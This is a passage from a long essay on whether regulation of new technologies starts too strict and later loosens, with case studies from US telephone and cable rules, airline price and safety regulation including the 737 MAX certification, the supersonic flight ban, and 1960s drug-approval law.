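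In 1968 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow the Carterfone, which linked mobile radios to the telephone network. During the 1970s the agency replaced the general ban on outside devices with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

Of all the changes to telephone regulation, this one comes closest to relaxing a safety rule. AT&T was right that a badly made device could send dangerous voltages down the line. But standards could prevent that with much less burden than a ban, and the ban had kept most outside devices from building up a safety record. The ban was probably too strict even given what the FCC knew in the 1950s, at least for a cup with no electrical connection to anything.

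Long-distance service mattered more to AT&T's profits. The company overcharged for long-distance calls to keep local service cheap, so a rival that sold only long-distance service could undercut it. Microwave radio, which grew out of wartime radar, let a rival offer that service without stringing copper wires across the country. MCI, a tiny company, applied to run a microwave link between St Louis and Chicago, and the FCC approved it in 1969 after years of delay. MCI then kept adding services, often before asking the FCC for permission. When the FCC tried to stop it in 1975, MCI sued and won. By 1979 long-distance service was competitive.

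Langlois argues that American deregulation happened largely because the rules no longer fitted the economy, so entrepreneurs could profit by getting round them or changing them. MCI's lobbying was industry influence, but against the company that the rules protected. The FCC was also responding to a real change in technology. Industry influence and technological change could each explain the deregulation without anyone having discovered that telephones were safer than people had thought.

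### What the break-up did

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 for using its control of local lines to keep out competitors. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, and they became seven regional "Baby Bells".

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate the effect on invention by comparing patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it hadn't. Patenting in the two groups moved together from 1970 until the settlement, then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts, or roughly 1,065 more. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 percent.

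Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor. Bell's successor companies filed about 24 percent fewer patents but produced more of the highly cited ones. A monopolist also has little reason to replace its own products. In 1934 a Bell engineer developed an answering machine, and AT&T kept it secret because it expected people to make fewer calls if they feared being recorded.

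Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and cheaper computers were transforming telecommunications in the same years. The comparison with neighbouring technologies partly addresses that problem. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that the industry's research spending jumped after the break-up, so companies weren't just patenting more of what they already did.

The break-up is less clearly a case of deregulation. The settlement barred the Baby Bells from making telephone equipment and required them to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines. States continued to regulate local prices. AT&T's competitors gained freedom because the government imposed new duties on AT&T's former subsidiaries.

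The Telecommunications Act of 1996 followed the same approach in local service. It overrode state laws that protected local monopolies, but made the established phone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. The Economic Report of the President (1996) had argued for keeping safeguards until competition developed, so that monopolists couldn't stifle it. Hausman and Sidak (2014), in *Telecommunications Regulation*, warn that this can lead to "regulation forever", because competitors that can lease a network have less reason to build one. Hazlett, in *Economic and Political Consequences of the 1996 Telecommunications Act*, judged the early gains in competition modest by some standards, but impressive compared with those from the cable television laws of 1984 and 1992.

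### New technologies under old rules

Some later technologies faced strict rules early on, though the telephone had not. In 1947 two Bell researchers proposed a mobile telephone network built from small "cells", each with its own low-powered transmitter. AT&T asked the FCC for radio frequencies in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band. The FCC refused because it wanted the band for new television stations, which ended up with very few viewers. The frequencies it allowed could carry fewer than a dozen mobile calls at once in New York. In 1970 the FCC set aside a larger block, then cut it nearly in half at the suggestion of Motorola, which made the existing car phones. It began accepting applications for cellular licences only in 1982.

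Cable television followed a similar pattern. It began in the late 1940s as a way to bring broadcasts to places with poor reception, and it had a million subscribers by 1964. The FCC restricted it once it started competing with broadcasters in the cities. In 1966 the FCC largely barred cable companies from bringing distant stations into the hundred biggest television markets. It also limited the films and sports they could show. A court struck down the film and sports limits in 1977, and by the end of the decade the FCC was removing most of the other restrictions.

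Mobile phones and cable broadly fit the pattern of strict early rules that were later relaxed. But the FCC restricted them to protect television stations, and the restrictions ended when the disadvantages of keeping them became obvious. Dickinson's argument that regulation entrenches existing firms explains these cases better than public alarm does.

The FCC treated computers differently. By the 1960s businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the agency had to decide whether this was a kind of telephone service. In three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries, it chose not to regulate data processing. The first, decided in 1971, required large telephone companies to sell data processing only through separate subsidiaries. The second, in 1980, distinguished "basic" transmission, which the FCC would regulate, from "enhanced" services such as data processing,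 which it wouldn't. The third, in 1986, began replacing the separate subsidiaries with looser safeguards.

Here the same agency, under the same statute, was lenient towards a new technology and strict towards an old monopoly. This counts against any general rule that governments overreact to new technologies. The early commercial internet developed under the exemption for enhanced services.

### Cable prices, freed and controlled and freed again

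Towns had long set cable prices in return for letting companies lay cables under their streets. In 1984 Congress freed most cable companies from these controls, reasoning that three or more broadcast channels gave viewers enough of an alternative. The same law barred telephone companies from offering cable television in their own areas, which kept out the most likely competitors.

Crandall and Furchtgott-Roth (1996) report in *Cable TV* that by 1989 basic cable prices had risen more than four times as fast as consumer prices generally. Congress restored price controls in 1992, then voted in 1996 to abolish them for most services, effective 1999. Crawford (2014) compares price growth across these periods in *Cable Regulation in the Internet Era*.

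| Period | Price rules | Cable and satellite prices, yearly change | Nondurable consumer goods, yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1986 – Apr 1993 | Mostly free | +9.0% | +4.4% |
| May 1993 – Nov 1994 | Controlled | −2.3% | +1.1% |
| Dec 1994 – Dec 2005 | Loosened, then mostly free | +5.1% | +2.5% |
| Jan 2006 – Nov 2012 | Mostly free, with telephone companies competing | +2.4% | +3.1% |

Price controls lowered average cable prices, but companies found ways round them. After the first price caps in 1993, bills rose for nearly a third of subscribers, partly because companies moved popular channels into new packages that the caps didn't cover. The FCC couldn't order companies to keep popular channels in the controlled packages, because the First Amendment protects their choice of what to carry. Subscriptions had grown quickly while prices were rising, which suggests that many people thought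 the extra channels were worth paying for.

Competition worked better. Studies of towns where a second company had laid its own cables found prices 8 to 34 percent lower. In the table, cable prices rose more slowly than other prices after telephone companies entered the market, but Crawford knew of no study that isolated the effect of their entry.

This is the back-and-forth path, and both evidence and lobbying contributed to it. Congress restored controls after seeing what happened without them, so learning led to a stricter rule. The FCC began relaxing the controls in November 1994, nine months after tightening them, because of political pressure from cable companies. The later growth of satellite television was a better reason for the final loosening than any available in 1994.

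### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. In 2015 the FCC banned providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging them for faster delivery. It classified broadband as a telecommunications service, like the telephone, to gain the power to do this. It repealed the rules in 2017 and adopted similar ones in April 2024.

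The 2024 rules never took effect. A federal appeals court suspended them that August and set them aside on 2 January 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. The court held that broadband is an "information service" under the 1996 Act. That category descends from the enhanced services of the Computer Inquiries. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, a future FCC can't restore the rules in the same way without new legislation.

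All three FCC votes split along party lines, and each reversal followed a change of president. Little new evidence about the danger emerged between the votes. Opponents of the rules can point out that providers didn't start blocking websites on a large scale after 2017. Supporters can reply that California and other states adopted their own rules, which may have discouraged providers from trying, so the prevention problem applies here too. Capture doesn't explain the sequence well either, because large internet companies supported the rules for much of this period while broadband providers fought them. Each party seems to have kept its view and acted on it when it had the votes.

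### Rules that outlive their purpose

In March 2025 the FCC began a deregulation programme called "Delete, Delete, Delete". A year later it had removed about 1,274 provisions covering more than 338 pages, according to the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2026). *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) describes the aim as cutting "deadwood". Much of what the FCC removed was obsolete, including restrictions on closing phone booths, references to telegraph rules that it had repealed long before, and procedures for an auction that ended in 2017.

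The number of deleted provisions is therefore a poor measure of relaxation, just as the length of a rulebook is poor evidence for the ratchet. For example, the FCC's *Revisions to Cable Television Rate Regulations* (2025) removed 77 rules or requirements, but the agency knew of no community still regulating cable prices. It kept the rest because the 1992 statute still requires them.

Other changes have real effects. Jacobson (2026), in *FCC Formally Erases Congressionally-Mandated National TV Reach Cap*, reports that in August 2026 the FCC voted to repeal the rule barring any company from owning television stations that reach more than 39 percent of the nation's households. It will review mergers case by case instead. Broadcasters, who stand to gain from the repeal, had long complained that streaming services, a newer technology, faced no such limit.

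Techdirt's *Big Telecom, Robocallers, Love Brendan Carr's Plan To Lobotomize The FCC* (2025) attacked the whole programme as a gift to industry. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2026) agreed that several of the deleted rules were obsolete, but thought the FCC should consult the public before dropping substantive rules, as it had before adopting them. Under its shortened procedure, the FCC adopts a repeal and then allows 20 days for objections. Not everything has moved towards less regulation. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court backed, by eight votes to one, the FCC's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon over the sale of customers' location data.

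Supporters of deregulation can accept that the telephone rules came late, in response to monopoly, and still call them an overshoot. In a report summarised by the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, the economist Robert Crandall argues that legislators failed to predict how technology would change communications markets. In his view, their rules became unnecessary or irrelevant and harmed consumers through effects such as lost investment.

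This is a fair point. Officials can ask every year whether a rule still does more good than harm, given what they know by then. A rule that was reasonable in 1934 can overshoot by foresight in 1969 if the FCC keeps it after microwave links have removed the reason for it. This kind of overshoot is a reason to review old rules regularly and to be careful about applying them to inventions that nobody had in mind when they were written, but it gives a legislature no reason to discount its alarm about a new technology.

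In the 1996 Act, Congress required the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal any that competition had made unnecessary. Yet after a court struck down several of the FCC's local competition rules in 2000, the agency left them in the official code for another 25 years. They did little harm because nobody had to obey them, but an agency that slow to delete void rules may also be slow to notice when a rule still in force has stopped being useful.

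## Do safety rules loosen as price rules do? Aviation

Telephone regulation dealt mainly with prices and entry, so it can't show whether safety rules loosen in the same way. Aviation is a better test because it had both kinds of rule. From 1938 the American government decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and it also licensed pilots and approved aircraft designs. In 1978 Congress voted to end most of the price and entry rules but kept the safety rules.

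### Forty years without a new national airline

The first American passenger airlines depended on government airmail contracts, and a 1934 law tried to stop them from making excessive profits. Borenstein and Rose explain in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (2014) that the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 let regulators set minimum fares as well as maximum ones, and that attention moved from restraining airlines' profits to protecting them. Levine writes in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that the airlines lobbied for the 1938 act and that a lawyer for their trade association drafted it.

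The new regulator, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), was supposed to prevent "destructive competition". It let the sixteen existing long-distance airlines keep their routes and never admitted another. By the late 1970s mergers had reduced the sixteen to eleven, although passenger traffic had grown by about 15 percent a year.

In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, asked to fly passengers coast to coast for $79. The CAB gave the application low priority, then dismissed it under a rule that any application it hadn't heard within three years was moot. Levine, a lawyer at the CAB around that time, calculated that World would have made 30 to 40 percent on its investment. By 1976 the regular fare was $174.

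The CAB didn't control fares on flights that stayed within one state. That let economists compare its fares with those on similar routes.

| Year | Route under CAB control | Fare | Route within one state | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Boston–Washington | $24.65 | Los Angeles–San Francisco | $11.43 |
| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco, for interstate travellers | $44.00 | Los Angeles–San Francisco | $22.50 |
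| 1976 | Dallas–San Antonio, for interstate travellers | $37.00 | Dallas–San Antonio | $25, or $15 at nights and weekends |

The cheap airlines were subject to federal safety rules, which the California Public Utilities Commission (1968) noted covered all aircraft operating within the state. The comparison therefore comes close to an experiment that varied the price rules while holding the safety rules constant. Unusually heavy traffic on California's biggest route helped keep fares down, but estimates that allow for costs also suggest that regulation raised fares. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that the CAB had let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more than they could have without regulation.

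The airlines didn't make large profits from this. They couldn't compete on price, so they offered more flights, which left more seats empty. From 1960 to 1965 the California airlines filled more than 71 percent of their seats, at least 15 percentage points more than the national airlines. If a flight with 100 seats costs $3,000 to run, the cost per passenger is about $42 with 71 on board and about $55 with 55. When the CAB raised fares to restore profits, airlines added still more flights, and their costs rose again.

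### Deregulation and what it did to fares

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline regulation in 1975. According to Langlois, CAB officials and airline executives had the most trouble explaining why flights within California and Texas were so cheap. Levine still thought in 1976 that deregulation was unlikely, because the airlines, the aircraft makers, the regulators and congressmen from small towns all benefited from the existing system. Capture theory would have suggested the same forecast, which turned out to be wrong. Reformers appointed to the CAB by Presidents Ford and Carter, including the economist Alfred Kahn, began loosening its rules. Inflation also made policies that promised lower prices popular. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the CAB closed at the end of 1984.

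Fares fell after deregulation, but they had already been falling. Borenstein and Rose report that the average fare per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978 and 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. For a better comparison, they use a formula that the CAB devised shortly before deregulation to calculate reasonable fares from airlines' costs, and that the Department of Transportation still updates. In 2011 actual fares were about 26 percent below the formula's, which would mean that passengers gained about $31 billion that year.

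However, the formula assumes that planes are 55 percent full, and by 2011 they were 83 percent full. If regulated airlines would have filled their planes equally well, the formula's fares should be 27 percent lower, and the whole gain disappears. That estimate seems too pessimistic, since planes flew less than half full in the early 1970s and the California airlines had shown that competition could fill them. Passengers probably gained a good deal, but nobody knows how much. Not all of them gained, since nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare.

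Airline deregulation is better evidence than anything in telecommunications that governments learn from experience. The fear in 1938 was that open competition would wreck the industry, but routes outside the CAB's control later provided evidence that passengers could do well without the rules. The fear partly came true. Forty-seven new airlines had started by 1984, and forty-eight airlines disappeared between 1984 and 1987. But air travel kept growing. Langlois reports that the share of Americans who had ever flown rose from 49 percent in 1971 to 81 percent by 1997.

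Airline price controls also did not return, unlike those on cable television. Airline bankruptcies after the attacks of September 2001 led to calls for new controls on capacity and fares, but Rose reports that the government adopted them only on a limited scale, in Hawaii.

### Safety rules written after crashes

Safety regulation started later than the claim about early overreaction suggests. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and for the next 23 years people in most of the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a licence. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licences for pilots and aircraft and federal air traffic rules. Aviation companies sought the Act because they thought the business couldn't grow while so many planes crashed. Airlines still have reason to accept safety rules, because a crash by one careless airline frightens every airline's customers.

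After that, the rules accumulated, often in response to crashes.

| Crash | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, 1956 | 128 | A 1958 law creates what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with control of the national airspace |
| A TWA jet hits a mountain near Washington, 1974 | 92 | Airliners must carry alarms that warn of approaching ground |
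| An airliner and a small plane collide over Cerritos, California, 1986 | 82 | Airliners must carry collision-avoidance equipment |
| Fire breaks out in the cargo hold of a ValuJet plane, 1996 | 110 | Cargo holds must have smoke detectors and fire suppression |
| A commuter plane stalls near Buffalo, New York, 2009 | 50 | New airline co-pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from about 250 |

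Some of these rules came late. After a fire in 1988, accident investigators recommended better fire protection in cargo holds, but the FAA refused because it thought the benefits didn't justify the cost.

The 1,500-hour rule for co-pilots is a better candidate for overshoot. Both pilots in the Buffalo crash already had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule wouldn't have kept either of them out of the cockpit. Congress has kept the rule, though regional airlines blame it for a shortage of pilots. Pilots' unions answer that the crashes stopped, but many other things changed at the same time, so the good record isn't enough to show whether this rule helped.

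Flying became much safer over the decades in which these rules built up. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the worldwide risk of being killed each time a passenger boarded a plane fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 750,000 in 1978–87 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. From February 2009 to January 2025, American airlines had no passenger crash that killed more than one person. Then an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and the FAA closed part of the helicopter route. Records showed 85 dangerously close encounters between planes and helicopters near that airport in roughly the three years before the collision.

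The long improvement in safety came partly from better engines, flight simulators and weather forecasts, so it doesn't show that every rule was worth having. But it is evidence against the fear that airlines competing on price would skimp on safety until planes crashed more often. Borenstein and Rose find little evidence that price regulation and safety regulation affected each other much.

Regulators have also loosened some safety rules because flying became safer. For decades, airliners with two engines had to stay within an hour of an airport, in case one engine failed. The FAA extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988 for aircraft with reliable enough engines. For the three-hour limit, it wanted no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours of running.

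On a ten-hour flight, the two engines run for 20 hours between them, so at that rate the chance that one stops is 20/50,000, or 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 3/50,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 42 million. With engines that failed ten times as often, it would be a hundred times higher, or about 1 in 420,000. The one-hour limit may therefore have been right for older engines, and relaxing it doesn't show that regulators had overreacted.

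### Letting manufacturers check their own designs

The largest loosening of safety rules changed who checks a new aircraft. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a design, so for decades it appointed engineers at the manufacturers to do some of the checking. The manufacturers paid these engineers, but the FAA chose them and they reported to FAA staff. Rules adopted in 2005 allowed the FAA to authorise a unit inside a company to do this work, with the company choosing and managing the engineers. Boeing moved to this system in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

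The FAA had sensible reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know more about its aircraft than officials do, and the FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers wanted more delegation because waiting for the FAA delayed their sales. Congress pushed the agency to delegate more in 2012, and again in a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018.

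Twenty-four days later, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 on board.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software known as MCAS to push it down. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

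During testing in 2016, Boeing raised the limit on how far the MCAS software could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but it didn't send the FAA a revised safety assessment. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that FAA staff hadn't known enough about the software to assess it properly. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

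A House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also had money at stake, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. It persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

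Delegation was one of several causes. Boeing chose a design that depended on one sensor, and Indonesian investigators also found faults in maintenance. The FAA made a serious mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying. FAA engineers might also have missed the original flaw if they had done all the checking. But under the older system, more of the people checking the design would have answered directly to the FAA, and Boeing would have found it harder to keep what they knew inside the company.

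The increase in delegation looks more like lobbying than learning by the tests for distinguishing them. The companies that stood to gain had asked for it, their arguments were mainly about cost and delay, and harm followed. Some legislators may sincerely have taken the excellent safety record as evidence that manufacturers needed less supervision, but that inference is risky because close supervision may have helped produce the record.

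In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it inside companies. The FAA can't delegate work on new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about them. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and supervisors who put improper pressure on the engineers acting for the FAA face fines.

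Safety oversight continued to both loosen and tighten after the Act. The Act required airliners certified more than two years after it passed to have modern cockpit alerts, but in 2022 Congress exempted two versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing make other improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA capped Boeing's production. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs on individual planes that the agency had taken over after the crashes.

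### Faster than sound

The ban on supersonic flight fits the claim about strict early rules better than anything else in aviation safety. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government flew supersonic military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing 1,253 booms, and about a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with the noise. In 1973, three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers, the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

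The ban on supersonic flight over land looks defensible given what people knew at the time. According to FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers in 1973 couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. The agency said then that it objected to the booms, not the speed, and that future aircraft might avoid them, so it allowed special flights for testing.

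Engineers have since learned to use differences in air temperature to stop some sonic booms from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so when an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves can bend back upwards. In January 2025 the company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound over California and reported no audible boom on the ground.

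On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the agency didn't publish its proposal until July 2026. Under the proposal, civil aircraft could fly at any speed if the pressure of their boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about 6 percent of Concorde's at cruising speed. The proposal doesn't itself lift the ban. According to the FAA's *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight*, the agency aims to finish this rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the repeal, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

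The FAA's proposal to end its ban on overland supersonic flights resembles the FCC's decision to replace its ban on outside telephone devices with technical standards. People on the ground would keep nearly all their protection, and manufacturers would get more freedom over how to provide it. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* reports that environmental and noise groups have nevertheless signalled opposition.

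The ban may have delayed the evidence that would have justified changing it, because companies had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic airliner that couldn't legally fly between American cities. But passengers may not have lost much. Concorde could fly at full speed over the ocean, yet airlines put only fourteen into service. Levine argued in 1976 that nobody would contemplate such an aircraft if governments stopped controlling international fares, because its tickets would cost so much more than ordinary ones. After 1978, most American travellers chose cheaper flights over faster ones.

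## How could we tell that a rule was too strict? Medicines

The best attempts to measure overshoot directly, instead of inferring it from a later relaxation, come from research on medicines. Companies launch many new drugs a year, countries regulate the same drugs differently, and trials measure how much good each drug does. Researchers have therefore tried to count the drugs that companies might have developed under looser rules. Nobody can count the quiet supersonic airliners that engineers might have designed without the ban on overland flights.

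### Fifty-six years to a strict law

American drug law was weak at first. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, after journalists exposed patent medicines that contained alcohol and opium. It banned adulterated drugs and false labels, but companies could still sell most new drugs without testing them or asking permission. Vaccines and serums had needed licences since 1902, after contaminated batches killed several children. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels covered a drug's ingredients but not claims about what it cured. Congress outlawed false claims of cures the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to cheat.

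In 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law didn't require the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had labeled the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

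The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. Companies could sell the drug if the agency didn't object within sixty days. They could also supply unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use, with almost no supervision.

Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that arrangement. It was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought the company hadn't tested it adequately. Even so, Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, about 20,000 patients took them, and ten deformed babies were born. He says the country escaped something worse through luck and a kind of dedication that no system should count on.

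Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now needed FDA permission before testing a drug on people, and had to prove in well-controlled studies that it worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA did not respond. As a rough measure of the burden, Seidman reports that one company's applications grew from 27 pages in 1938 to 430 in 1958 and more than 72,000 in 1968, though these were for different drugs.

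Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and useless drugs since 1959, and the disaster gave his stalled bill the votes it needed. This fits Romano's argument that legislators in a crisis adopt whatever proposals advocates already have.

The first strict law on ordinary medicines therefore came 56 years after the first law on them, and after two disasters. This history differs from that of the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were strict from the outset, but a law that comes late can still be too strict.

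### Counting the drugs that never arrived

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first full estimate of what the 1962 amendments had cost. New chemical entities are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced about 42 of them a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from earlier growth in demand, using measures such as the number of prescriptions. He used it to forecast later years and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual numbers to the amendments.

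He then valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. If a patient would pay $10 for a drug that costs $4, the patient loses $6 when the drug never appears. According to Seidman, Peltzman put the yearly loss from fewer drugs and less information about them at $300 million to $400 million, and added about $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition.

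The amendments also saved money that patients would have spent on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors, demand for each drug would have fallen as they learned how badly it worked. He found that demand was about the same four years after a drug's launch as at the start, so he put the saving at only $100 million. That leaves a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

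He was more tentative about safety. He thought the amendments had so far neither prevented much harm nor blocked any extraordinary advance. But he suggested the country would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new drugs.

Peltzman's estimate of the waste assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. Seidman doubts that they can without large controlled experiments. Many patients recover anyway, so a useless drug can keep its reputation for years. When the FDA reviewed products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 ineffective. Peltzman cited expert panels that rated fewer than 10 percent of new chemical entities ineffective. Both figures may be right, because the FDA's review included many combinations and reformulations of older drugs.

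FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman's model allowed for the earlier decline, and he replied that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, report that most academic lists also show a fall in important drugs. They found that new chemical entities launched in 1957–61 accounted for 20 percent of prescription drug sales by the end of that period, while those launched in 1967–71 accounted for only 5.5 percent. If the amendments had mainly removed drugs that nobody needed, new drugs' share of sales should have fallen less.

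A more serious problem is that Peltzman blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Researchers may already have made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Better methods of detecting harm were also making tests more expensive.

### Britain and the drug lag

All of those other causes should have affected Britain too. British officials began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, but they didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered per dollar of research.

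Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about two. The study's fuller statistical models imply that regulation raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. So Peltzman probably overstated the effect, but the FDA was wrong to suggest that there was hardly any.

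Britain's later experience supports this reading. Its research productivity fell by 58 percent between 1966–70 and 1970–74, as it began to require proof of effectiveness, while productivity in the United States fell by 26 percent. The comparison has weaknesses. The British figures cover only two years before 1962, and American rules may also have hurt British companies that hoped to sell in the United States, which would make the estimated effect too low.

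William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He found the United States well behind, a gap that people came to call the "drug lag". British doctors considered many of the missing drugs important, while American doctors had mostly never heard of them. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained from getting drugs sooner and had suffered little extra harm.

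Practolol, a heart drug, shows how hard it is to value the missing drugs. It suited some patients with asthma who couldn't take the only similar drug on the American market. Doctors later found that it could cause serious eye damage, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution seemed to be harming these patients in 1973, but a few years later it seemed to have protected them.

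Wardell's work seems to have influenced the FDA. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one deeply distrustful official could block them. Its managers reorganised the reviews, and in 1974 the director of its drug bureau withdrew the earlier claim that Americans were missing no important drugs.

Critics in Congress saw the reorganisation as a surrender to the drug companies. An official inquiry in 1977 found that managers had used improper methods to sideline the toughest reviewers, but that industry didn't dominate the agency. According to the inquiry, the new managers had decided for themselves that approvals should be easier. Learning played a larger part in this relaxation than in most others, although Seidman couldn't establish whether Wardell's evidence or the managers' existing views mattered more.

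### Why officials fear one mistake more

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a bad drug or by keeping a good one from patients. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and their families can testify against the officials who approved it. Patients who die because a good drug arrived late die of the disease they already had, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes them as buried in "an invisible graveyard".

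Suppose an urgently needed new drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives in its first year and a 10 percent chance of killing 2,000 people before anyone notices. Approving it now saves an expected 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 700 lives. But an official who gets blamed only for deaths the drug causes faces a 10 percent chance of ruin and gets no reward if the drug saves lives. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that the agency couldn't find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count.

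Drug companies push the other way, and in 1974 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that industry pressure was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups. Seidman also points out that favouring visible victims can lead to too little protection. Governments will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner, but comparatively little per life saved on making mines safer. Leaded petrol harmed children whom nobody could identify, and officials neglected it for decades.

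### A different standard for each disease

Because patients vary, a useless drug may do well in a trial by luck. By convention, trials limit the chance of this to 2.5 percent, and the limit is usually the same whether a disease is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated, for each disease, the limit that would minimise the total harm to patients.

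They measured harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient. The harm from rejecting an effective drug depends on how bad the disease is with existing treatments, so they set it at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed that a drug entering the trial has a 50% chance of working.

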